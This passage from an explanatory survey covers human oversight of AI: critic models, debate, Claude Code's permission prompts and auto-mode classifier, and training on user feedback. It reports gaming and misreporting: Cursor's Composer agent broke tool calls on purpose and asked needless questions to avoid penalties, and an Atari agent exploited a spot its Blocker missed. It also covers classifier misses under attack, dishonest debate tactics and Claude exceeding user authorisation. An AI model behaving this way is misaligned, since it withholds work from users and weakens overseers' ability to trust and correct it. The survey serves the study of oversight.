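A model can also critique the work first to show a person where to look for flaws. In *Self-critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people found about 50 percent more flaws in summaries when they had a model's critiques.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to critique computer code. Contractors took code from ChatGPT, inserted a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had just found it. They then compared critiques of the code, and the researchers used the comparisons to train the critic with RLHF. Because the contractors had planted the bug, they knew what a good critique should mention.

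People preferred the critic model's critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time on code containing bugs that ChatGPT had made. The model also found more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it reported some problems that didn't exist. Human reviewers who worked with it found about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. The method suited fairly short answers whose errors a reviewer could point to in one place.

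Later systems have tried to limit invented problems by checking the critic's work as well. A critic that is rewarded for giving a proof the right mark can still make up the flaws it reports. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues therefore trained a second model to judge whether the reported flaws were real, and used its verdicts to train the critic.

OSVerify, a proof checker from 2026, divides the work in a similar way. One agent breaks a proof into parts and flags possible errors, and another decides whether each is a false alarm, a minor error or a substantial one. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports how many wrong proofs OSVerify caught when it could reject at most 5 percent of correct ones. Liu works with OSVerify's developers, so these are the developers' own figures.

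| Method | Putnam competition proofs | Hard2Verify proofs | First Proof research problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model as judge | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote of 16 judgements | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained second agent | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

The zeros mean that a single judge could stay within the limit only by passing every proof. The researchers used weak models for these tests to imitate problems that a model cannot handle reliably.

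Suppose a developer has 400 unchecked proofs, of which 40 are wrong. At its best rate for research problems, OSVerify would catch about 25 of the wrong proofs and miss 15. It could also reject 18 of the 360 correct ones. An expert would then read the 43 rejected proofs instead of all 400, but about 4 percent of the accepted proofs would still be wrong.

With a stronger model, OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions survived revision. OSVerify also found an error in a proof that Liu co-wrote, after 12 rounds of checks with three leading AI systems had found none. Repeated checks give little reassurance if the checkers share a weakness. Goel, Strüber and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become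 more capable, and that AI judges favour models similar to themselves.

People can check what a critic reports more easily than what it misses. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge flagged 29 errors in AI-written proofs, and two experts confirmed 26. The experts checked every flagged error, but only 18 of the 371 proofs that the judge put in other classes. If a tenth of those 371 proofs contained errors, a random sample of 18 would miss them all about 15 percent of the time.

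### Debate before a judge

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a debate in which two models defend different answers in short, alternating statements and a person picks the winner. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser, which encourages each model to expose the other's mistakes.

Debate is a form of decomposition in which the opponent chooses which part to inspect. If every claim in an argument rests on five others, and the argument has ten layers below the main claim, the bottom layer contains 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, claims. A debater that disputes the conclusion must name the supporting claim that fails, then the one below that, and so on. After ten choices, the judge has a single claim to check. Irving and colleagues showed that, in theory, a judge with limited time could settle far harder questions by judging a debate between perfect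 debaters than by checking an ordinary proof.

"AI Safety via Debate" tested a simple version of debate with handwritten digits. The judge, a neural network that saw only six pixels of an image, was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9 percent when two debaters chose them.

Debate had mixed results with people. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) found no benefit from short debates. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues tested longer debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), between people who had read a story and with judges who had not. Judges were right 84 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent when a single adviser argued for an answer that might be wrong. Khan, Hughes and colleagues replaced the debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive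 LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help.

The judges in these experiments lacked information, and would probably have done well after reading the story. The debaters in the study by Khan and colleagues could also quote the text, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested more kinds of task in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), with weaker models as judges. Debate beat a single adviser throughout. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, as in mathematics and coding, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. A mathematician who can't follow a proof still has the whole text, so their situation is closer to that of the judges in the tasks where debate helped least.

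In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues estimated how often a weaker model could oversee a stronger one in four games. They assumed a gap in ability of 400 points on the Elo scale, which is used in chess. Oversight succeeded 51.7 percent of the time in debate but only about 9 to 14 percent in the other three games, one of which involved finding a backdoor hidden in code. The games are much simpler than real supervision, but the results suggest that success in one kind of oversight is weak evidence of success in another.

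### Learning from a weaker supervisor

The other methods try to improve the judge. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI asked in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) whether a strong model could learn the right behaviour from a judge who makes mistakes. They used a small model as a stand-in for the human supervisor. It labelled examples, a much larger model trained on those labels, and the researchers compared the result with the large model trained on correct labels. They measured

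share of the gap recovered = (result with weak labels − supervisor's accuracy) ÷ (result with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time and the large model reaches 90 percent when trained on correct labels, the gap is 30 points. A large model that reaches 75 percent when trained on the supervisor's labels has recovered half of it.

On language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80 percent when training also encouraged it to keep its own confident answers where they conflicted with the labels. GPT-4 presumably already had much of the knowledge it needed and learned from the labels which task to do. But on the task most like RLHF, predicting people's preferences between chatbot replies, the basic method recovered only about 10 percent of the gap.

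The researchers also warned that a small model's mistakes may be harder for a large language model to imitate than a person's. A large model is trained on a huge amount of human writing and can predict human errors well, so it may learn to reproduce them.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train a model without a supervisor's labels. The method searches for mutually consistent labels that the model can predict from one another. On tests of mathematical checking, truthfulness and helpfulness, training on these labels matched training on correct ones and beat training on crowdworkers' labels. The method works only for ideas that the model already represents clearly, so it can't teach a preference peculiar to the developer. Consistent labels can also be wrong, and the researchers needed tests with known answers to check them.

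### Is judging easier than doing, and truth easier to defend?

Some work is far easier to judge than to produce. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Liu recounts that in August 2026 three researchers working with Claude announced one with 668 rows, the smallest size for which nobody had found an example. A computer can check it by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, and the check doesn't depend on how the grid was found.

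There is no quick way to check a long proof unless it is written in Lean, which lets a computer verify it. When OpenAI attempted ten research problems in February 2026, it wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Experts thought at least five of the attempts were probably right but rejected one the company had been confident about, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. In October, OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced it is correct before they release it.

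The assumption holds better for the narrower task of correcting an error after someone shows where it is. Liu notes that models can often do this even when they fail to find the error themselves. This helps explain why critiques and debate can work, but both still need a participant who can find the error.

Irving and colleagues claimed that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. The experiment by Khan and colleagues supports this, because judges became more accurate when the researchers made both debaters more persuasive. But in 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how a dishonest debater could win with what they called an obfuscated argument. Suppose an argument contains 1,000 claims, one of which is false. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong, but neither debater can tell which claim is false. A judge who checks one claim at random will find it true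 99.9 percent of the time.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a remedy in which one model breaks a claim into parts and the other assigns each part a probability of being true, without having to find the exact error. The paper proves that an honest strategy can win under these rules, provided the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. It isn't known how many real arguments meet that condition.

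A persuasive model can also convince a judge without a sound argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. AI systems were reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters, even when the experts chose their topics, researched them in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. The AI's advantage persisted after the experts practised against it and saw what it would have written at key moments. This advantage came from supplying more information faster. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, the coached experts could match it.

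These experiments measured persuasion and did not test whether two opposing models help a judge find the truth, so they don't refute debate. They do show that it is risky to rely on a single AI adviser, or to expect a person to argue the other side against one. An earlier study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A judge who is impressed by the number of factual claims in an argument may therefore be rewarding false ones.

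Developers could limit the length and speed of each debater's messages, which would give the judge time to check some of the facts. But the same limits would apply to the honest debater, who may need a page to refute a false claim made in one sentence. The debaters could also share a mistaken belief, especially if they are copies of the same model, and then neither would have a reason to challenge it.

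## How do people correct or stop a system while it acts?

Someone supervising a robot arm, or a program that is about to delete files, has to react before the next action. They can correct the action, block it or shut the system down, and developers can use each of these reactions as feedback.

### Why a copied skill falls apart

A simple way to teach a machine to drive is to record a good driver and train a policy to copy what the driver did in each situation. But the recording contains only the situations a good driver gets into. If the policy drifts towards the edge of the road, it has no examples to follow there, so it is more likely to make another mistake and drift further.

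Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how quickly errors can add up when a policy imitates an expert. If the policy has a probability ε of acting differently from the expert in the situations the expert meets, its mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length, reaching as many as T²ε over T steps.

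For example, suppose a racing kart makes five steering decisions a second, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong while the kart is on the expert's usual path. After one wrong decision, the kart leaves that path and every later decision is wrong too. It will make 4.9 wrong decisions on average in a 20-second run and 18.8 in a 40-second run, so doubling the time nearly quadruples the errors. If the kart could return to the path immediately after each wrong decision, the averages would be only 0.1 and 0.2.

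Ross and his co-authors proposed a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The expert drives first, and training produces a policy that copies them. Then the policy drives, and the expert records what they would have done in each situation it reaches. A new policy learns from all the data collected so far, and the process repeats. After enough rounds, at least one of the policies has an extra cost, compared with the expert, of no more than about

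u × T × ε

plus an amount that doesn't grow with the length of the task. Here ε is the error rate in situations that the learners themselves reach, which may be harder than the expert's. The number u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If u is 3 and ε is still 0.1 percent, the first term is 0.3 for the 20-second run and 0.6 for the 40-second run, so doubling the time only doubles it.

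The researchers tried this with a human expert in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. A policy trained to copy the expert's driving didn't improve with more laps of data, because the laps were all similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., where a planning program played the expert, the copying policy often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so it had never demonstrated how to get unstuck. DAgger's policies learned to get out because they got stuck during training and received the expert's advice there.

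DAgger's guarantee is useful only when the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes. If a wrong turn sends the kart over a cliff and it can't get back to the track, u can be as large as the number of steps remaining, and the guarantee is no better than the one for copying the expert.

DAgger also gives the expert the awkward job of naming the right steering for a kart the expert isn't driving. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a paper on training robots, describes several later alternatives. In HG-DAgger, the supervisor decides when to take over. ThriftyDAgger calls for help based on how unfamiliar or risky the situation is. RLIF treats the start of a takeover as a negative reward, so the supervisor needs to notice that something is going wrong but doesn't have to be especially good at the task. According to the paper, the operator generally still has to watch, decide when to intervene and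 supply the correction. UniIntervene++ gives those jobs to a second learning agent and keeps human takeover as a backup.

### Blocking an action before it happens

Corrections come too late if the first mistake hurts somebody. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether a person could prevent every catastrophe while an agent learned by trial and error.

"Trial without Error" (Saunders et al., 2017) describes a method in which a person sees each action the agent proposes before it takes effect. If the action would be catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one and the agent receives a penalty. A program records every proposal and whether the person blocked it. A classifier called the Blocker learns from these records to make the same decisions, then permanently replaces the person.

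The researchers used three Atari games. Nothing in an Atari game is really a catastrophe, so they declared certain outcomes to be catastrophic.

| Game | Declared catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | Deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame |

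Two of the researchers watched slowed-down games for about the first four and a half hours of training. They chose catastrophes that could be prevented by changing an action at the last moment, so the person watching didn't need to play well. Many real disasters begin with a decision made much earlier, when the danger is harder to recognise.

In Road Runner, an agent could score more by dying at the right moment, because it then repeated part of the first level, where it earned more points than on the second. The first Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, however, the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer, the Coyote, to kill it. The Blocker apparently failed to detect the danger there, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. The two researchers were motivated, but in a few hours of labelling they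 had made enough mistakes to affect the result. They spent 20 minutes correcting their labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

Penalties alone worked less well than blocking: agents that received a large penalty for each catastrophe, but were not blocked, never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, even an agent that had mastered the game kept attempting them about once every hundred games. The attempts stopped only when the researchers turned off both learning and random actions. They concluded that the agent kept forgetting how bad the outcome was, so the Blocker had to stay in place after training.

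The researchers also estimated how much human time the method needs:

time = seconds per judgement × situations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, each judgement took 0.8 seconds, a catastrophe came up once in 166 situations, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of catastrophes, which works out to about 4.4 hours of watching. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, catastrophes came up only once in about 100,000 situations, so collecting 120 examples would take about 110 days of continuous watching. Saunders and colleagues estimated at least a year for Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which agents explore slowly.

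A well-behaved agent is harder to supervise in one respect, because the person has to watch just as closely but almost never sees anything to stop.

### Agents that ask first

Some present-day agents wait for permission before they act. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. In early 2026, it asked by default before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). This looks safer than the Atari experiment, where an action went ahead unless the person blocked it, but the user has to keep approving actions to get any work done.

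In March, Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts, and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 percent. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed. As of June, nearly half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to permit practically any command.

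A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 99 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 99 percent of all commands. Measuring reviewers' attention requires showing them commands they should refuse.

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command during a coding session, using 1,053 paid testers recruited through a research vendor. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through the session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

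The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main problem, because testers missed about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early on. Some may not have read or understood the prompt. They may also have cared less than usual, since they were in a test environment with no project of their own to lose. The experiment is good evidence that a prompt alone doesn't make people check, but the rates could be quite different for engineers working on their own systems.

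Anthropic used these results to support replacing most prompts with an automated check called auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on several plans in August. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. The testers refused only six commands that it allowed, so combining their decisions with the automated check would have blocked 943.

The company ran this study itself, and it benefits if its agent runs for longer without interruptions. Its evidence from real use is also weaker than its evidence from the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. But a model graded the harm rather than a person, and users, who choose their own mode, may choose differently for risky work.

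Auto mode passes the veto from a person to a classifier, as the Atari experiment did. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue for an action. In the March tests, it blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" is asking for work on a proposed code change, but hasn't clearly authorised overwriting the project's history.

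Automated screening could make better use of people's attention. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which ten are dangerous. A person who reviews them all will find one dangerous action in every thousand. At the March rates, the classifier would block about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. A person who reviewed only those 48 would find that about one in six was dangerous, which would make it much easier to take the job seriously. The other two dangerous actions would go ahead without review.

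In practice, people review even fewer actions, because Claude usually tries another approach when one is blocked. The user takes over approvals after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

As in Road Runner, an agent may find dangerous actions that the classifier misses. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested for such misses with artificial attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, it missed 7 percent of those attacks, down from 12 percent. Training an agent with the classifier in place could make misses more common, as happened with the vetoes that Williams and colleagues tested.

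### Do experienced users supervise more selectively?

A study that Anthropic published in February 2026 gives a more favourable picture of human supervision. New users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5 percent for new users, as Blockchain News reports. Anthropic, quoted in CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, interprets this to mean that people stop reviewing each action and step in when needed.

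That may be right, but there are other explanations. A user who is asked to approve each action can stop the agent by refusing. Once the prompts are off, the same user has to interrupt the agent instead, so some of the increase in interruptions may replace earlier refusals. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, on which the agent goes wrong more often. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces the study's text, includes Anthropic's caution that some of the move to automatic approval may reflect users changing the default to suit their preferences.

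The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concluded that experienced users don't intervene much more often than less experienced ones, and they still leave about 91 percent of turns uninterrupted. More importantly, an interruption rate doesn't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. For example, someone could stop the agent twice over the style of its code but miss the command that deletes a database.

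The best support for selective supervision is that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. They may reject plans because they dislike the approach, not because they see a danger, but they do seem to think about them. A plan comes once, in ordinary language, and concerns a goal the user has in mind, while a permission prompt may contain a line of code that is hard to judge on its own.

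Some people also supervise more closely when more is at stake. *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer stories from Anthropic, describes an engineer who runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to. When the agent reviews a colleague's code for him, he goes back to approving each comment himself. This is one satisfied customer's account, but the policy is sensible because a bad comment to another team is harder to take back than a bad edit to his own files.

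The evidence that people approve individual prompts too readily is stronger than the evidence that experience makes them good supervisors. Only the first claim is supported by an experiment, and its subjects were testers who had no stake in the work. Repeating the experiment with experienced users who agreed to occasional harmless decoys in their own projects would test both claims. Developers can also use interruptions as training data, but they would need to label an interruption over coding style differently from one over a deleted database.

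### What European law requires of oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring, credit scoring, education and critical infrastructure. A programming agent doesn't fall into this class just because it runs commands. The Act's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures suited to each system's risks, autonomy and setting.

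As appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the people assigned to oversee it to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or a similar procedure.

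A stop button is the easiest of these to check, since an inspector can press it. The provision on automation bias is harder to check. It requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the tendency, but awareness may not change what they do, and the article doesn't set a minimum share of errors they must catch. Anthropic's testers could refuse any command but rarely did when it mattered. Their situation differs from that of an official reviewing benefit claims, but the readers in Wen and colleagues' study were also free to reject wrong answers from trained models, and they accepted most of them.

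For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, the law also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. There is an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the law considers the requirement disproportionate. Two inattentive reviewers can still miss most errors. If each independently caught 13.6 percent of errors, the rate in the coding experiment, together they would catch about 25 percent.

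None of these duties applies yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, and FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the obligations affected. The date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and machinery. According to the opening text of the law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for checking compliance had made the burden heavier than expected.

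The same law weakened organisations' duty to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. Organisations now have to take measures to support their staff's learning instead. A separate article will still require overseers of high-risk systems to have competence and training. Providers and regulators could use the delay to test oversight by planting known errors in realistic cases and counting how many the overseers catch.

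## How does a product learn from what its users do?

Interrupting an agent and clicking a link are both forms of implicit feedback. Search engines learned from clicks long before chatbots learned from their users. Each search produces a list of results, and a click is an easily collected hint about which of them was useful.

### Clicks depend on what people see

People can only click on what they see, and they mostly look at the top of the list, so results near the top get extra clicks because of where they are. This effect is called position bias. Suppose 1,000 people search for "ibuprofen and blood pressure" and 900 of them see the first result. One in five of those 900 clicks on it, which makes 180 clicks. Only 300 people look as far as the fifth result, but two in five of them click on it, which makes 120. If the search engine ranked pages by raw clicks, the less useful page would stay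 on top and keep collecting clicks because of its position.

A search engine can correct for position by dividing each page's clicks by the number of people who looked at it, which gives 20 percent for the page in first place and 40 percent for the page in fifth. It can estimate how many people looked by swapping the two pages for a small share of users. If the same page gets three times as many clicks in first place as in fifth, about three times as many people look at first place.

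Another remedy is to treat a click as a comparison. Someone who skips two results and clicks on the third probably prefers it to the two above, but may never have seen the fourth. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) describes this as reading clicks as relative preferences rather than absolute judgements. Neither remedy shows whether the page helped, since a misleading title can also attract clicks.

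### Deciding when to suggest code

Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit. The programmer can accept a suggestion by pressing Tab or keep typing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains the model on these reactions, using a service that handles over 400 million requests a day. The results below for this system and for Cursor's coding agent are the company's own.

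A wrong suggestion distracts the programmer, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

If the user has a 40 percent chance of accepting a suggestion, showing it earns an average reward of 0.15, so the model should show it. If the chance is 10 percent, showing it loses 0.15 on average, so the model should show nothing. People set the threshold at 25 percent by deciding that one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also accounts for the suggestion's size.

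The company trains the model with a policy gradient, a method that makes actions more or less likely according to the reward they earned:

gradient of the average reward = average of (reward × gradient of the logarithm of the action's probability)

Suppose the model shows its suggestion half the time in a given situation, and one adjustable number controls how often. If that number is converted to a probability in the usual way, the gradient of the logarithm of the probability of showing the suggestion is 0.5. Each acceptance pushes the number up by 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, and each rejection pushes it down by 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. If users accept four suggestions out of ten, the total push is 4 × 0.375 − 6 × 0.125 = +0.75, so the model will show the suggestion more often. If they accept one in ten, the total is 0.375 − 9 × 0.125 = −0.75, so the model will show it less often.

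The average in the formula covers actions chosen by the current policy. After an update, the old records come from the previous policy. For example, if the new model makes longer suggestions, the old records contain few reactions to suggestions of that length. Cursor therefore needs on-policy data, meaning data from the current model, so it releases each new version to users and records how they respond. In September 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours.

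The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. If the second figure is a relative increase, as it appears to be, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. For example, if the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would make 79, and users would accept about 30 and reject about 49, down from 70. The drop in rejected suggestions benefits someone trying to concentrate, but it doesn't show that the accepted code was any better.

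### Training on the code that users keep

Developers can't learn what a programmer wanted from a rejected suggestion alone, but they often can from the code the programmer writes next. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model at the Chinese company Tencent on the code users ended up with. When the model makes a suggestion, their program records the text before and after the cursor. Once the user edits that surrounding text or moves to another file, the program takes whatever code is now between the two parts. A language model trims this to what the user needed at the time, and a further check removes faulty code, passwords and personal information. The completion model is then trained on the result as a demonstration of what it should have suggested.

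Some of the examples are empty, to teach the model when not to make a suggestion. With 50,000 examples, the best mixture had one empty example for every ten with code. With too many empty ones, the model tended not to suggest anything.

Tencent Cloud's developers accepted 25.7 percent of code suggestions from a model trained on a fixed set of human-written data. Over five months, that rate rose to 35.7 percent. The share of users' code that came from the model grew less, from 35.2 to 38.3 percent. Users outside the company also accepted more suggestions, 37.6 percent compared with 25.0 percent. These are the company's own figures. The researchers kept improving several parts of the process, so we can't tell from the figures how much each part contributed.

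Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the code left in the gap may be a quick compromise rather than the best solution. Training can also become circular. If a hurried user accepts a suggestion without reading it, the program will treat the model's own output as the user's considered answer.

### Two loopholes in a coding agent's reward

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor describe a similar system for Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. They had mostly trained it in simulated programming environments. Because the person directing the agent is harder to simulate than a computer, they also began to train it on real users' reactions.

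In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from sessions with the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards and updates the model. It then runs a set of tests on the new version and releases it if it isn't significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delays fell by 10.3 percent. The company didn't publish sample sizes or margins of error for these figures.

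One way Cursor's agent learned to avoid bad rewards was to produce broken tool calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. The agent has to produce a tool call in the correct format to read a file or run a command. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid calls, so a broken call let the agent avoid a bad reward. The company fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

The other loophole was to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Part of the reward depended on the quality of the agent's edits, so asking a question let it avoid a penalty. Suppose a good edit scores 1, a bad one scores −1 and a question scores 0. If an edit has a 40 percent chance of being good, its average reward is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so asking scores better even when the request is clear. Jackson and colleagues noticed that the agent was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

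In both cases, the agent had learned to avoid the penalty for a failed attempt by taking an action that carried no penalty. The Tab model is meant to have such an option, because a programmer who sees no suggestion can keep typing. But someone who has asked an agent to change a file gets nothing from a broken tool call.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder with real users, because they want to get something done and will react badly if they can't. This is plausible for failures that users notice. But the students in Wen and colleagues' study accepted nearly half of the wrong programs they were shown, and a faulty edit can stay in a codebase because nobody has found the fault.

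### What people say next

Chatbot users rarely press a feedback button, but many write another message. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations.

| Kind of message | Share of user messages |
|---|---|
| First request | 27.1% |
| New request | 40.4% |
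| Another attempt, with feedback or clarification | 26.5% |
| The same request again, with nothing added | 4.8% |
| Praise | 1.3% |

After the fifth turn, attempts with feedback made up 83 percent of messages. People who got a good answer straight away had probably left by then, so the figure doesn't mean that most users are dissatisfied.

Jin and colleagues turned these conversations into training data in two ways, which they call reinforcement learning from human interaction. The first uses follow-ups that contain feedback. If a user replies "Could you add some numbers?", the model rewrites its earlier answer to include them, and DPO training treats the rewrite as better than the original. The second needs no follow-up. A language model summarises a user's preferences from their past conversations, the assistant writes 64 replies to a request, and a reward model picks the best and worst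 for that user.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and had OpenAI's o3 compare its replies with ChatGPT's original ones. With the rewriting method, the Llama model's win rate rose from 32.5 to 52.0 percent. In a test with ten people, participants preferred the trained model's replies to the untrained model's 72.6 percent of the time.

However, a version that wrote new replies without seeing the original answer or the user's feedback had a win rate of 46.3 percent, so about 70 percent of the improvement didn't depend on what users had said. One possible reason is that the researchers had replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from Llama, so the users' comments were about replies that were no longer there. Filtering also affected the results. In another comparison, training on rewrites raised the win rate by 23.4 points when a reward model had removed the poor ones,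 but by 2.5 points when they were unfiltered.

A developer can also do without rewrites and reward models. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, start from the observation that a model can often see what was wrong with its reply once it has read the user's next message. They feed the same request to the model twice, once with the follow-up included as a hint and once without, and compare how likely each token of the original reply is:

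signal for a token = ln(probability with the follow-up ÷ probability without it)

Suppose an assistant tells a user that they can take ibuprofen, and the user replies, "But I take lisinopril" (a blood pressure drug). If the model's probability for the opening "Yes" is 0.8 without this message and 0.2 with it, the signal is ln(0.2 ÷ 0.8) = −1.39, and training makes that opening less likely. If the user had instead asked for the product of 27 and 4, the second probability might be 0.79, and the signal would be only −0.01. The researchers found the same pattern in real models, where unrelated follow-ups produced signals close to zero.

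The researchers trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that were chosen because they contained feedback. Qwen3-8B improved on every benchmark, including AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions, where it rose from 49.3 to 51.9 percent. The smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9 to 46.1 percent on AlpacaEval but got slightly worse at hard maths and coding prompts. When Qwen3-8B was trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, it gained less on AlpacaEval and got slightly worse at the hard prompts.

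This method relies on the model to interpret the follow-up correctly. If a user insists that a correct answer is wrong, and the model tends to give in, the answer will probably look worse in hindsight and training will make it less likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish well-meant feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

### A heart for one message in a thousand

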